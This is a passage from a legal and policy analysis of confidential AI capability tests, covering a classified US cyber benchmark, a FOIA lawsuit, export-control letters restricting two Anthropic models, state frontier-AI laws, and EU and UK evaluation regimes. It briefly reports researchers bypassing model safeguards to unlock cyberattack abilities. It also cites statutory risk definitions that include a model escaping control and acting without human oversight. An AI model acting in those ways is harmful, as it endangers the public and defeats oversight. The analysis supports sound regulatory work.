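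On 4 March 2026 a federal court in California refused to block AB 2013 while the case continued. According to Musser, the court found that xAI had not shown that the law's general disclosures threatened any trade secret. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, and the appeal was still pending in June. The decision suggests that an agency could require a developer to publish a general account of its safety testing with little risk of a successful takings claim, but it offers much less guidance on a demand for detailed training methods.

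Musser suggests that regulators could reduce the risk of takings claims by not promising to keep submitted information secret. Some legal scholars doubt this would work, because the government may not be able to require a company to give up a constitutional right to get a licence. The approach also seems poorly suited to dangerous-capability tests, because it would give developers more reason to withhold information that testers need. An agency could instead promise to keep the model and its training methods secret, and state in advance which results it will publish.

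### A leak that a court cannot undo

Courts can often limit the damage from a commercial leak. If Adams had passed TrueAllele's code to a rival, a judge could have punished him, ordered the rival to stop using it and awarded Cybergenetics damages. The company might not have recovered everything, but its loss would have been mostly financial. If an expert leaked a working method for making a biological weapon, a court could not remove that knowledge from everyone who had read it, and the people endangered by the leak would not be parties to the case.

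The main safeguard in *Pickett*, excluding competitors, would do little to prevent this, and the threat of punishment would not stop an honest expert from losing a notebook. For this material, an agency has to prevent leaks by requiring security clearances, closely controlling the room and allowing very few readers.

Much of an AI test may not be that dangerous to disclose, however. If a leak would only let developers game some of the tasks, the agency could write replacements, and a court could order whoever leaked the originals to pay. If 190 of 200 tasks were of this kind and the other ten contained dangerous methods, the developer's expert could inspect the 190 under an ordinary protective order, while a cleared reviewer checked the ten.

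If the agency would not show those ten tasks even to a cleared reviewer, it could leave them out of the score. A model that had passed eight of them would have 116 passes out of 190, or 61.1%, and would still need a licence. If it had passed all ten, its score would be exactly 60%, and the agency could not require a licence.

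## What happened when the United States made its AI benchmark classified?

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, calls for a classified government process to test AI models' skill at cyberattacks. The threshold that brings a model under the order is also classified, so the secrecy covers far more than a few dangerous tasks. On 12 June the Commerce Department restricted two of Anthropic's models in a letter it didn't publish. That letter came from a different department and relied on a different law, and its reported cause was unrelated to the benchmark.

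### What the order set up

Section 3 of the order, as printed by the Federal Register, gave a group of agencies 60 days to do two things. They had to develop the classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, makes that determination after consulting other officials. The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework through which a developer can:

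- ask the government whether a model under development is covered
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days
- help choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, that get the model early

The 30-day period ends when the developer gives the model to the trusted partners, not when it releases the model to the public. The order sets no limit on how long the partners may have the model to themselves. A developer that cooperated fully might therefore have to wait much longer than 30 days before it could sell the model to everyone else.

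The order tells officials to share "such assessments with AI developers and researchers as appropriate". Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that the threshold is also classified and available to developers only "as appropriate". The order itself provides for slightly less disclosure, because it applies that phrase to assessments of what models can do and doesn't mention sharing the threshold. An official could follow the order and tell a developer how its model performed without disclosing the threshold.

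Two clauses limit the order's legal force. Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licence or permit for developing or releasing a model. Under section 5(c), the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court. A developer that never received its assessment couldn't sue for it under the order, though section 5(c) can't take away constitutional or statutory rights.

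The order makes public only two of the six things an agency might keep secret about a test: that there is no duty, and a two-word description of the capability. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out to Congress that the order does not define "covered frontier model". The law firm Ropes & Gray warned clients that developers may not know in advance whether their models meet the threshold, and that nobody outside the government will be able to comment on the criteria.

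The choice of agencies also reduces outside scrutiny. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) are jointly responsible for setting up the tests. CISA is the civilian agency that helps companies and local governments defend their networks, but the administration has cut CISA's staff by a third, according to the Brennan Center, a legal research institute. The NSA will therefore probably do most of the technical work.

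### What the White House would say about the framework

On 3 August a White House official told Axios that the framework was complete by the deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The official wouldn't say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

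Officials went through the framework with invited companies the next day. Three people familiar with the discussions told Axios that only participating companies would get the details (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). The order doesn't require the White House to publish them.

Some of the contents leaked anyway. According to unnamed people briefed on the meetings, cited in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. It does not clearly define "state of the art" or "national security risk". During the government's review, the developer must keep the model in a high-security environment, limit its own employees' access and log who uses it.

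Officials also encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. Testing at that stage makes sense, since an early version may behave differently from the product. But by the time a developer learned whether its model was covered, it would be too late to plan the model's training around the threshold.

The framework reportedly exempts open models, which anyone can download. If so, a benchmark score alone doesn't determine whether the government reviews a model. Two models could have the same cyberattack skill, and the government would ask to see only the closed one, which its developer plans to keep on its own servers. The exemption is hard to justify on safety grounds, because a developer can withdraw a closed model but can't recall an open one. The exemption may not last. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials told the industry they were considering extending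 the framework to open models.

### The lawsuit over the framework

On 7 August, the nonprofit Protect Democracy asked four agencies, including the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act. ONCD answered that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources, according to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026). The group sued on 1 September and asked the court to order disclosure by the end of the month.

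Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) seeks the framework's text, the terms of participation, the participants' names, and the criteria for deciding who gets early access, but not the classified benchmark or the threshold. Even if the group won everything it requested, a developer would therefore still be unable to tell whether its next model is covered. The group argued that it needed the records quickly because developers release new models every few weeks or months, so the information could be out of date before an ordinary lawsuit ended.

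The two sides reached an agreement in September. In a report to the court on the 15th, Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four kinds of record:

- the text of the framework
- the terms on which companies take part in GOLD EAGLE, a government clearinghouse for fixing software flaws
- documents identifying the trusted partners
- records identifying the legal authority for the framework and for GOLD EAGLE

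On 30 October ONCD replied for all four agencies and withheld everything. The Information obtained the letter, but the fullest public account of it is Bot Mutiny's blog post *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), which also describes the index accompanying the letter. The government had found 30 records totaling 60 pages and claimed that it could not release any part of them.

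| Record | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July | 7 | 1 (national security), 3 (secrecy under another statute), 5 (internal and presidential advice) |
| Draft executive order on AI security, dated 24 May | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI companies naming trusted partners, dated 25 June to 17 September | 46 | 1, 3, 4 (confidential business information) |

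Exemption 1 covers only properly classified information. In August a White House official referred to the framework as unclassified, but in October the government told Protect Democracy that disclosing the withheld material could cause "grave damage to national security". Officials may have classified the framework after the August statement, or the official may have been mistaken. Or perhaps only a few passages are classified, but then the government should have been able to release the rest.

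The other exemptions claimed for the framework don't obviously fit it either. For Exemption 3, the government relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which, as Protect Democracy describes it, protects participants who share cyber information, but the government wrote the framework itself. Exemption 5 mostly protects advice that officials give before a decision, but the White House had said the framework was complete and then gone through it with companies. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, who filed his own request, told Mitchell that such final decisions are "textbook public records". He may be right, but a judge who reads the seven pages might find something in them that Hammond couldn't have known about.

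The government has a better argument for withholding the names of the trusted partners, because ONCD derived them from customer lists that AI companies had submitted in confidence and that competitors would want.

The earliest of these messages, from 25 June, was sent five weeks before the framework was finished, so officials seem to have been clearing companies for early access before they had settled the rules for doing it. The only record the government produced on its legal authority was the draft order. That isn't necessarily a defect, because a voluntary scheme needs little legal authority.

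Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on the exemptions by 6 November, and the court appears not to have issued one by early December.

### The halt to public assessments

While the NSA was taking charge of the classified benchmark, CAISI, the government's civilian testing centre that had published the assessment of GLM-5.2, stopped publishing. The government has since renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found in November that the centre no longer makes its research public, and that in August members of Congress had begun asking why.

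The Associated Press gives neither a reason nor an exact date for the halt. Nobody has produced evidence that secrecy had spread from the NSA's benchmark to CAISSI's work, although the order's 60 days also ended in August. The centre had other troubles. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. One director lasted days, and the next resigned within months. Two former officials also told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its own offices.

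Whatever the cause, developers no longer get new CAISI assessments, which were the best official guide to how the US government sets up a cyber test, including which tools a model gets and whether its safeguards are on. A developer that can't see the NSA's method can still build a practice test from CAISI's descriptions, but it will have to rely on old ones.

### The letter to Anthropic

On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export its Mythos and Fable models or to give any foreign person access to them, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The company had ninety minutes to comply, according to Protect Democracy. Anthropic said it couldn't block only foreign users at such short notice, so it switched off Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for everyone.

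The department didn't publish the letter or its reasons. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites press reports that another US company had alerted senior officials. Researchers had reportedly found a way to bypass the models' safeguards and use their full cyberattack abilities, such as finding unknown software flaws and writing code to exploit them.

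Anthropic said that the order cited "national security authorities" and that the government was worried about reported ways of bypassing the safeguards, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and that other companies' models shared them.

None of this involves the classified benchmark. On 12 June the agencies still had seven weeks to develop it, and the concern was a failure of safeguards, which a test of raw capability doesn't measure. The Congressional Research Service also treats the suspension and the order as separate approaches.

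The restriction ended in two stages. On 26 June, a second letter allowed certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5. It gave no such exemption for Fable 5. On 30 June, the department lifted the controls on both models. According to Protect Democracy, it is not public who the first trusted partners were or how they were chosen.

### The law behind a private letter

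Export regulations let the Commerce Department inform a single company by letter that it needs a licence for particular transactions. Just Security explains that the department has used these private "is-informed" letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers. A public rule often follows. A letter is quick and doesn't reveal to the buyer what the government knows.

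The letter to Anthropic was much broader. Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds for it. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation about the risk that a product will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the public evidence supports some risk of this kind, but knows of no precedent for using that risk to justify a licence requirement that covers every foreign person worldwide.

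It's also unclear whether the law covers access to an AI model. A customer who types a question into Claude receives an answer, but the model stays on a server. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that using software remotely isn't an export if no code or technology is transferred. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it didn't already have it.

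A company that receives such a letter can't challenge it in the usual way. The Export Control Reform Act, at 50 U.S.C. § 4821, exempts decisions under it from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including the sections that let a court overturn an agency's decision as arbitrary. The department doesn't have to take public comments either. It must still publish rules of general applicability, but it can argue that a letter to one company isn't such a rule.

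A company can still claim that a letter violates the Constitution or exceeds the department's statutory powers. Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada, sued on the second ground on 23 June. The department lifted the controls a week later, so a court may never decide whether they were lawful. Legion's founder (*Rothrock (2026), in Declaration of Arthur E. Rothrock in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion*) later supported Protect Democracy's request for the framework.

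### What the benchmark and the letter took away

If the NSA finds that a model is over the threshold, the developer may legally decline to hand it over and may still release it. The developer would have little ground to demand a hearing, because it would lose no protected interest. It would also struggle to argue that it lacked fair notice, because it faces no penalty for misjudging the threshold.

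The binding letter barred Anthropic from offering two finished products to foreign customers. The company would have had a respectable claim to a hearing under *Ralls*, the wind farm case, since it already owned the models. The government could have replied that delay was dangerous, because each extra day online might have done harm if strangers really could get a working attack tool out of Fable 5.

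Urgency can justify acting before hearing from a company, but it doesn't justify withholding the evidence from the company soon afterwards. Anthropic was disputing a fact that testers could have checked by trying the same bypass on other companies' models. If it worked equally well on them, there was little reason to restrict only Anthropic's. It isn't publicly known whether officials made that comparison during the 18 days, or whether they showed Anthropic the report that had alarmed them. Anthropic had also learned from its dispute with the Defense Department that officials could misunderstand how its models worked.

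The fair-notice complaint is weaker, because the letter set requirements for Anthropic's future conduct and didn't punish it for past conduct. Still, the department's three opinions had given the company good reason to think it could offer remote access without an export licence. It couldn't have factored in the risk of this letter when it decided to build the models.

Officials could combine the two measures. Section 3(c) prevents anyone from reading a licensing power into section 3, but it doesn't limit the Commerce Department's powers under other laws. The department imposed a licence requirement on Anthropic ten days after Trump signed the order. If it required an export licence for every covered frontier model, the NSA's classified threshold would determine which models needed one, and a developer could break the law without knowing that its model was over the limit. Mayer Brown suggests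 that the department could instead publish a control once it has worked out which technical characteristics concern it, so that developers would know roughly where the limit is.

### Is the voluntary scheme compulsory in practice?

Several critics think the word "voluntary" is misleading. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the scheme a "de facto licensing regime" in Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*. The Next Web called it a gating mechanism. These are predictions about how companies will respond to pressure. A fair test is whether a developer that refuses to take part would lose something it would otherwise keep.

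The critics' best evidence is OpenAI's release of its new models on 26 June, while Anthropic's models were still under restriction. At the government's request, but without any public order, OpenAI limited the release to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI described this as a short-term step while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process. It had just seen what the Commerce Department could do to a competitor in ninety minutes, and that very likely played some part in the decision.

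A person familiar with the discussions said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces". Ropes & Gray expects a subtler pressure as most large developers join and customers, investors and courts start to treat participation as the normal standard of care. According to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), smaller AI companies worry that buyers may come to prefer closed models that are seen as having government approval.

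There is also evidence that the framework is not compulsory. A developer could lawfully avoid review through the reported exemption for open models, though this would be expensive because it would have to give its model away. Many companies with less advanced models will probably never face a review. Semafor reported a concern in the industry that companies outside the meetings might not opt in because they knew too little about the framework. That concern would be unusual if the framework were really compulsory.

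No developer is publicly known to have refused a review and then either suffered for it or released its model without trouble. OpenAI's decision is one case with several possible explanations, including that the company wanted defenders to have the models first. The scheme probably puts heavy pressure on the few companies at the frontier and very little on anyone else. That pressure falls short of a legal duty, but a court could decide otherwise if it found that officials treated the framework as binding, as the EPA had treated its guidance on PCBs.

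The withheld documents would help answer the question. If the framework lets a developer withdraw during a review, or release a model over the government's objection, the critics have probably overstated their case. If the 28 messages show officials deciding which customers a company may serve, the scheme is closer to a licence.

### How much of this needs to be secret?

The administration has only briefly explained its secrecy. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI safety* reports the White House's argument that national security tests could contain classified information. Mitchell also heard that the framework was still evolving. A Semafor column adds the strategic reason that early access lets the government learn which attacks will soon be possible, which a country would rather not share with its rivals.

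These arguments are convincing for the test itself, and few critics dispute this. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, told Mitchell that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none to hide "how the program works". The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, would also withhold anything that could help someone carry out an attack, but it wants the government to publish the definition of a covered model, the meaning of "state of the art" and the evaluation criteria.

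Cato's strongest argument is that the public gains little from a safety review if outsiders can't tell whether the reviewers were competent or whether a company passed because of its political connections. People can have the same doubts when the government restricts a model, as they did when Commerce singled out Anthropic.

The fact that the framework is evolving is a much weaker argument for secrecy. Agencies often change their rules and publish each new version. A company planning a training run has more need to see the framework if it keeps changing.

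Some parts of the framework may be harder to publish than Cato acknowledges. Publishing exactly how an unreleased model is stored could help a thief, and naming a water company that has early access to a powerful cyber tool could make the company a target. The government could remove those details and publish the rest, including how a developer asks for a review, how long the review can last, which officials decide, and what happens if the developer disagrees.

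Publishing the definition would not help developers much if it's as vague as the leaks suggest. Theresa Payton, a former White House chief information officer, told Mitchell that nobody had a great understanding of what would put a model "in the penalty box". The Semafor column suggests that the government has so far worked out very little to hide. If so, officials would have to decide what "state of the art" and "national security risk" mean before a developer could use the framework to judge its own model.

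## How do other AI laws handle confidential tests?

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on catastrophic risk from AI, but none includes a government test of what a model can do. All three laws apply to developers based on the computing power they use and their revenue, and let them write their own capability tests. The European Union also uses computing power as its first criterion, but its executive body, the European Commission, can test a model itself. Britain has a government institute that tests models, but no law that attaches consequences to the results.

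| | What triggers the duties | Who writes the capability test | What may be withheld | How a developer can challenge a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California (SB 53) | Training above 10²⁶ operations, with more duties if revenue exceeds $500 million | The developer | Trade secrets and security-sensitive details in published documents | By defending a lawsuit that the attorney general brings |
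| New York (RAISE Act) | The same | The developer | The same | The same, plus a hearing before fines over a registration statement |
| Illinois (SB 315) | The same | The developer, with a yearly outside audit from 2028 | The same, including parts of the audit report | The same as in New York |
| European Union (AI Act) | Training above 10²⁵ operations, or a decision by the Commission | The developer, but the Commission can run its own test | Business secrets and the Commission's internal documents | By replying to preliminary findings, then in the EU's courts |
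| United Kingdom | Nothing | The AI Security Institute | Details of the method and sensitive results | There is no binding decision to challenge |

### Public triggers and private thresholds

The three state laws share much of their wording. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy of the statute, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A "large frontier developer", which has the most duties, is a company that trains such a model and, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use the same two figures. New York's governor signed the current version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026),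 and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Both figures are easy to check in advance, although further training counts towards the total. A model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations is under the limit, but another 2 × 10²⁵ of fine-tuning would take it over. A company that adapts someone else's model may not know how much computing power was used to train the original.

California's legislature also tried to ensure that developers can know when its law applies to them. Each year from 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update these definitions. It must consider whether a developer could tell, before training or deploying a model, that the law would apply, and whether outsiders could verify this. The department must also align its recommendations with any definition in a federal law or regulation, as far as that suits the state law's purposes. It would have good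 reason not to copy the threshold for a "covered frontier model" under Executive Order 14409, because that threshold is classified, so developers couldn't tell in advance whether a model met it and outsiders couldn't verify it.

Each large developer must publish a framework explaining how it sets and applies thresholds for deciding whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The statutes define that risk as a model contributing materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing certain acts, such as a cyberattack, without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. The states don't choose the test, the score or the tasks. According to an analysis for a California State Assembly committee,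 SB 53 prescribes no particular standards for the disclosures and only requires developers to explain whether and how they deal with these risks.

A developer's threshold still has legal force once the developer adopts it. In all three states, the attorney general can sue a large developer that doesn't comply with its own framework. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation in California. In New York and Illinois, it is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A developer would have difficulty arguing that it had no notice of a threshold it wrote itself. It could contest the facts in an ordinary lawsuit, using its own test items and transcripts as evidence.

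### What the states give up

Suppose two developers use the same cyberattack test, and both of their new models score 70%. The first developer's framework promises extra safeguards for models that score above 60%, while the second's sets the threshold at 80%. If both release their models without extra safeguards, only the first developer, which promised more, has broken its framework and may have to pay a penalty, even though the models are equally dangerous.

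That gives a cautious company a reason to promise less. A company can also change its framework later, and if the change is material, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. The first company could apparently raise its threshold to 75%, release the model the next day and tell the public afterwards. Bad publicity may discourage this more than the $1 million penalty, which is less than 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any company that these laws count as large.

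The published results may also lack detail. An earlier analysis for the California State Assembly described amendments that would have required developers to disclose when a model exceeded the developer's own capability thresholds. The enacted law requires summaries of the risk assessments and their results, which might reveal this, but it doesn't separately require developers to report that a model crossed a threshold.

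California's legislature also acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies' models, which a computing-power trigger can miss, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and might require another law. These weaknesses are substantial if the aim is to stop dangerous releases, but they matter less if the aim is to make companies explain what they do, which is the purpose the legislature described.

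The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), a bill introduced in May by Senator Gounardes, would move the state closer to setting its own standard by requiring minimum standards for developers' frameworks. If those standards ever included a capability score, officials would have to choose a test for it, and New York would face the problem of basing a legal standard on a confidential test, which it has so far avoided.

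### Who checks a redaction?

All three state laws let a developer black out parts of the documents it publishes, but only when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe the kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret. It must also keep the full version for five years.

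A developer could use this sensibly by publishing a 60% threshold and a description of its test while withholding the tasks. It could also redact the 60% by calling it a trade secret. The public would then know as little about the company's threshold as about the federal one, although the company would still know what it had to do.

No official has to approve a redaction. Hattingh (2025) criticised this in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, when the laws were still bills. He argued that almost any valuable information a company keeps confidential can count as a trade secret, including a method of safety testing. He gave the example of a new and efficient test that competitors could copy from its basic idea alone. A developer might lawfully redact the whole test, and readers could not then judge whether it worked.

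Hattingh proposed an exception for information that the public needs in order to be reasonably informed about a catastrophic risk. A developer could no longer withhold such information merely because it was a trade secret. He also suggested a procedure for checking redactions:

1. The developer sends its redactions to the attorney general with its reasons.
2. The attorney general compares them with the legal standard.
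3. If the attorney general objects, the developer can respond and suggest another way to disclose the information.
4. The developer publishes the revised document.

Regulators of hazardous chemicals and fracking already have ways to challenge companies' claims of secrecy, so this would not be a new kind of burden. Hattingh also thought the exception should come early, because generous redaction rules lead companies to expect secrecy, which strengthens any later takings claim. xAI's challenge to California's training-data law, AB 2013, suggests that developers will sue over even modest disclosure duties.

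For dangerous-capability tests, the checking procedure seems more useful than Hattingh's exception, which applies only to trade secrets. A developer that wanted to hide a weak test of biological knowledge could instead claim that publishing it would endanger public safety. Sometimes that would be true, and an official would have to read the redacted passage to find out, so the procedure should cover redactions on every ground.

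The enacted laws include neither proposal. According to Hattingh, the draft bills outside California let the attorney general ask for the unredacted safety document. The final New York and Illinois texts do not expressly grant that right. An attorney general could still sue, arguing that an unnecessary redaction made a document non-compliant, and ask the court to order the developer to produce the full version it had to keep, but this is a slow way to learn a hidden threshold.

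Illinois gives the full text to one outsider, an independent auditor. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that, of the three states, only Illinois requires independent audits. Large developers must hire an auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify as large developers, whichever is later. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the auditor must have demonstrated competence, including technical expertise. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the findings.

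The auditor can read the unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the law. The developer then publishes a redacted audit report and sends the same version to the state. A private auditor that the developer chose therefore sees more than the attorney general normally does.

The audit also has a limited purpose, which is to report whether the developer has substantially complied with its duties and how well its internal controls work. If a framework promises extra safeguards for models that score above 60% on a test, the auditor should notice that the developer released a model scoring 70% without them. But the auditor doesn't have to judge whether 60% was a sensible threshold, and the statute doesn't expressly require a check of the test's answer key. Hattingh doubted that auditors hired by developers would have the interest or expertise to settle disputes about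 trade secrets.

### The European Commission's power to test

The EU AI Act puts extra duties on providers (roughly what American laws call developers) of general-purpose models with systemic risk. The European Commission describes this as a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models, or from others with an equivalent impact. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is in this class, but its provider can try to rebut that presumption.

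The Commission can also designate a model below the limit, using criteria in Annex XIII. These include the size of the model and its training data, how many businesses use it, and its results on benchmarks and other evaluations. The annex doesn't specify a benchmark or a score. A capability test result could therefore help bring a model under the extra duties, although it would be one criterion among several.

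Providers have to evaluate their own models for systemic risk, but the Commission doesn't have to accept the results. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations* gives two grounds for an official evaluation. The Commission's AI Office can check whether a provider is complying with the Act if the information the Office has collected is insufficient, and it can investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. Blue Note Logic's *Power to conduct evaluations* shows that the request for access must give its legal basis, purpose and reasons, but that list doesn't require the Commission to reveal the tasks.

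The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed procedure. It has been in force since 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). The Commission can ask for access to the model's weights, source code and hosting systems, including the same levels of access as the provider's own staff. It can also make the provider switch off logs that would record the evaluation, but only as far as needed to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality.

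Switching off the logs would keep the provider from collecting the questions and training its next model on them, but it would also leave the provider without a record of what its model did. If the Commission later relied on a score, the provider would need the Commission's transcripts to dispute it, so the Commission ought to preserve them in full.

Article 78 of the Act requires the Commission and others involved in enforcement to protect confidential information they obtain in their work, such as trade secrets and source code. The implementing regulation binds outside experts to the same rule. These provisions mainly protect a provider that hands over a model. They don't clearly settle whether the Commission may hide its own test from that provider.

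### What a provider can see before a fine

*Article 101* of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must find that the provider intentionally or negligently broke the Act, or failed to supply information, take a required measure or give access to a model. Before imposing a fine, it must send the provider its preliminary findings and give it a chance to be heard. The Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

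A high score is therefore not an offence in itself. Suppose a provider reports that its model completes 40% of a set of cyberattack tasks, but the model completes 62% of 200 similar tasks in the Commission's private test. The Commission might use that score as evidence that the provider negligently underestimated the risk, and the provider would want to check the score.

Once a provider receives the preliminary findings, the implementing regulation gives it two levels of access to the file. The company itself receives every document the findings mention, with confidential parts removed. A few named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can see all the documents on the file without redactions, with some exceptions. They may not share the contents or use them for anything beyond the case, and the Commission can require them to read the documents at its premises.

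These terms resemble an American protective order. An expert may not work for the provider when the Commission sets the terms. If the expert joins the provider or a competitor during the investigation or within three years afterwards, both the expert and the provider must tell the Commission. The expert can take such a job without waiting three years, so the Commission would depend partly on the expert's promise not to use the test items there.

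Time may be a bigger problem. The provider gets at least 21 days to answer. In that time, an expert working 40 hours a week and spending an hour on each task would get through only 120 of the 200 tasks. The Commission can set a longer deadline or extend it on request, and a dispute over marking would be a good reason for either. The written reply is limited to 50 pages, but evidence in annexes doesn't count, so a list of disputed marks could go there.

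The EU rules also include a procedure close to the one Hattingh wanted. The Commission can make a company justify each claim that information is confidential and supply a version that others may read. If the Commission disagrees with a claim, the company has a week to object before the Commission decides whether to disclose the information. But this procedure concerns documents in an investigation and doesn't give the public a right to read them.

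### Could the Commission rely on an unpublished test?

The Commission could probably use an unpublished test, as long as the provider's outside experts could examine it before any fine. Evaluations under the regulation are expected to be confidential, and its rules on access to the file would let someone check the 200 tasks without making them public. A secret threshold would be much harder to defend. In *Heinrich*, the EU's highest court refused to let an unpublished annex impose obligations on individuals. If a provider had to delay a model that scored above 60%, the 60% threshold would look like part of the obligation.

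The regulation is less clear about test items that the Commission wrote itself. The right to see the file doesn't cover the Commission's "confidential information, correspondence, and internal documents". The Commission might argue that its answer key is an internal document. The provider would reply that the Commission can't rely on a score while withholding the answers behind it as internal documents. The same provision doesn't stop the Commission from disclosing information it needs to prove an infringement, but it doesn't plainly require disclosure either.

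Another exception lets the Commission withhold a document even from the outside experts in exceptional circumstances. It must weigh the document's importance to the provider's defence against the harm that disclosure would do to the party that submitted it. That test suits a competitor's trade secrets but fits badly with a question about growing a virus, where disclosure would endanger the public. The Commission would probably have to protect such a question under the exclusion for confidential information. In *ZZ*, the EU's highest court required disclosure of at least the essence of the grounds for a decision, so a provider should still learn what kinds of task its model had passed and under what conditions.

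The implementing regulation covers only evaluations and proceedings that may end in a fine, so the right it gives providers to see the file doesn't apply when the Commission designates a model as a systemic risk. A provider that objected to a designation based on a private test would have to rely on rights in other parts of the Act and in general EU law.

The Commission can also act urgently before it opens proceedings. If it sees a risk of serious damage and finds an apparent breach of the Act, it can stop a provider from making a model available on the market. The provider can't see the file until later, when it receives preliminary findings. A short ban may be justified while officials investigate a serious danger, but a ban that lasted for months based on a score the provider couldn't see would leave it in much the same position as Anthropic when the US Commerce Department restricted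 its models.

### Testing without a legal consequence in Britain

Britain's AI Security Institute keeps the details of its method confidential. It publishes some of its results but withholds material that is commercially sensitive or bears on national security. Readers can therefore learn that models are getting better at a certain kind of attack, but they cannot check the tests behind that finding.

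The institute isn't a regulator, and developers decide whether to release their models. If it found that a model completed 62% of its private cyberattack tasks, no British rule would require a license for scoring above 60%. The developer could still release the model, so it would have little ground for a fair-notice or due-process complaint, as with the NSA's voluntary benchmark. A wrong result could still embarrass the company or mislead ministers, but the institute can correct a mistake without having to undo a ban.

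The result of a voluntary test can still have legal force elsewhere. Suppose a developer promises in its California framework to delay any model that the British institute considers capable of a serious cyberattack. The institute reports that a new model is capable of one, but the developer releases it anyway. California's attorney general could sue the developer for breaching its framework, and a California judge might have to decide whether a confidential British test was right. The developer could avoid this by making a weaker promise, such as only to consider the institute's findings.

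## How could a sealed test be checked without publishing it?

A judge who has to decide whether a confidential test gave the right result will need help from someone who can spot mistakes in cyberattack tasks or virology questions. A few trusted people can do that without anyone publishing the test. Cryptography can add evidence that nobody altered the test or swapped the model, but it can't show whether the questions are well designed.

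### Who could read the test?

The table compares five possible readers for the invented licensing test of 200 cyberattack tasks.

| Reader | Who chooses them | What they could see | What they could tell the developer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared employee of the developer | The developer, if the agency grants a clearance | The threshold and method | Whatever colleagues need in order to comply | Can't forget a task when they go back to building models |
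| Cleared outside lawyer | The developer | The whole file | Whether an appeal looks worthwhile, but not why | May read a faulty task without noticing the fault |
| Court-appointed expert | The judge, perhaps from names that both sides suggest | Whatever the judge orders | A report with the dangerous details removed | The court has to find and clear someone for each case |
| Standing technical panel | A public body, for fixed terms | Every task, answer and transcript | Its ruling on each disputed mark, in general terms | May grow too close to the agency |
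| Independent auditor | Usually the company that pays | Whatever the contract or statute allows | Draft findings, so that the developer can correct errors | Wants the client's business next year |

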